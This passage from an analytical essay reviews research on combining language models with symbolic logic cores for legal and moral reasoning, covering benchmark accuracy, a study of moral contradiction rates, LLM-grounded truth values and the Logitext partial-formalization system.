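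A symbolic core therefore has to compete with other methods as well as direct answers. In the *DeonticBench* experiments, GPT-5.2 got at most 28% of the tax amounts right by writing programs, less than half its score with tools. These results are hard to compare with those in *DAR*, though, because GPT-5.1's direct answers on the hard baggage cases scored 28% in *DeonticBench* and 86% in *DAR*. Details of the setup can matter more than the choice of method. All these models are also now out of date.

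Tools can improve accuracy without giving people the other benefits of a core. An agent leaves a log of its searches and calculations, but a care home manager couldn't use the log to confirm that the agent had applied the home's approved rules or would apply them the same way tomorrow.

### Are models that reason alone inconsistent?

A core gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same atoms. If language models contradict themselves on moral questions, that would be a reason to prefer a core even where the two are equally accurate.

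*Incoherent by Design?* reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The researchers gave three small models four moral scenarios, such as lying to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Each scenario came with three questions that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to virtues. The researchers compared the resulting 108 answers in pairs within each group of three.

The 78% is the rate for the duty-based questions about the mother, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%. The questions also differed in more than wording, since one asked whether it was right to lie to the mother and another asked whether it was right to tell her the truth.

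Some of the contradictions seem to come from the translation into logic. In a scenario about library funding, Llama 3.1 8B called spending on small branches "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which the formal version translated as an obligation. In another answer, the model said that favoring busy branches could also be justifiable, and the researchers counted the two answers as inconsistent. Translating the first answer as a permission would have avoided the contradiction.

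In a second example, about the mother, one answer said that the right choice "depends on the motivations and consequences", and the other said that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers translated "depends on" as "if and only if" and derived a strange equivalence between the two conditions. But a person can hold both views, and even the two formulas are consistent.

The study is therefore weak evidence about how often models contradict themselves, though they may well do so. A core would not automatically prevent contradictions, since the wording of a question can change the atoms the core receives.

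### From rules and statutes to ethics

The legal results probably overstate how much a core would improve accuracy on moral questions. Tax law involves many definitions and calculations, which a solver handles well. Moral arguments usually take few steps, and strong models can often work through them without a solver. In a study by Oh and colleagues, small models lost a lot of accuracy when they combined the clauses of a policy themselves instead of leaving this to a solver, and stronger models lost less.

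Immigration appeals may be the closest of these tasks to ethics, because they require weighing several factors, and six of the eight models did better on them when answering directly. In Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine's fishing-hook experiment, by contrast, separating reasoning from language worked much better than using GPT-4 alone. Both results are limited, because the first comes from 28 hard cases and the second from one story.

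Statutes also come with official answers, so researchers can measure accuracy. On a contested moral question, nobody can show that a chatbot's verdict is 60% likely to be right. It then matters more that people can see which rules and facts led to the verdict, which is a core's clearest advantage. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate system if its staff could find and correct the mistakes, but none of these experiments tested whether people can do so in practice.

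### Designs with less translation

If most failures come from translation, one remedy is to translate less of the text into logic. Two recent designs do this by having the language model interpret more of the text and using logic only to combine its judgments.

#### Asking the model for truth values

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) have the core query a language model whenever it needs the truth value of an atom. The language model therefore serves as the interpretation, which in logic is what assigns truth values to atoms, and no one has to list all the facts in advance.

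The system asks the model separately whether it can verify the atom and whether it can refute it:

| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Conflicting evidence |
| No | No | Unknown |

The researchers use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't let the core prove everything. They also store each answer, so an atom can't change its value halfway through a proof.

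They prove that the logic keeps two guarantees: the core derives only what follows from its premises, and it can derive everything that does. The proofs depend on how the logic combines truth values, not on where the values come from, so the guarantees would hold even if each value were chosen at random and then stored in the core. The guarantees therefore establish the premise about valid reasoning but don't make the premise about faithful input any more certain.

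Asking models both whether they could verify an answer and whether they could refute it made their definite answers more accurate. On 400 science questions, the larger models had an average F1 of 0.70 when they gave a definite answer, compared with 0.63 when they had to judge every answer true or false. But they gave definite answers to only 59% of the questions, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard ones. In about 30% of cases, they claimed they could both verify and refute the same answer.

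The researchers also built a set of rules about medicines, some of them deliberately false. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The core derived that Valium is not addictive, GPT-4o refuted this, and the system flagged the conflict. The system found 92 such conflicts among 712 derived statements and could keep reasoning about everything else.

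A moral reasoner could use the same method to flag a suspicious conclusion, such as that a resident who complained is not allowed to see her sister. The warning would be useful as long as a person decided what to do about it. If the model's output overrode the rule, the user would no longer get the conclusion that follows from the stated rules.

This design has trouble with private cases, because the model can answer questions about Valium from its training but has no information about a particular older person's falls. The core would have to include the message in its question, and the model could then misread the message, as any front end might. Allen and colleagues suggest adding such context but leave it for future work. The model also has to interpret the atom correctly, and a short name like SeriousRisk may not convey what the designers meant. People still have to translate the rules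 into logic.

#### Formalizing only part of the text

Logitext, the system that Oh and colleagues built, keeps most of a rule in its original words. Someone marks the clauses that need judgment and adds the logic that connects them. A care home's guideline might become:

> Tell the family if [the resident is at serious risk], unless [telling them would put the resident in danger].

The language model reads the message and judges each bracketed clause as written, so there is no need to invent a predicate and a gloss whose meaning might differ from the guideline's. Z3 handles "if" and "unless", which guarantees that the verdict follows from the judgments about the clauses, given the logic as marked.

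In their larger test, Oh and colleagues compared three methods on five legal tasks and five general language tasks. Logitext, which formalizes only part of the problem, beat ordinary prompting with examples on seven of the ten, but its losses were bigger than its gains, so its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 62% compared with 64%. A third method, in which the model translated the whole problem into code for Z3, averaged only 40%. Logitext did beat ordinary prompting on the moderation policies, which resemble moral rules more closely, but that test used only 12 messages per policy.

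Two main kinds of error remain. The model can misjudge a clause, which was the usual reason Logitext failed, or the person marking the text can get the logic wrong. In some of the legal tasks, a list like "x, y and z" gave examples, but the marked version required all three.

Logitext can also run in reverse, which could help people test a moral guideline before using it. Z3 lists the combinations of clauses that satisfy the guideline, and the language model writes a sample message for each. A care home manager could read a selection of these messages and look for cases where the guideline requires something nobody intended. On its own, GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the valid combinations that Z3 could find in the moderation policies.
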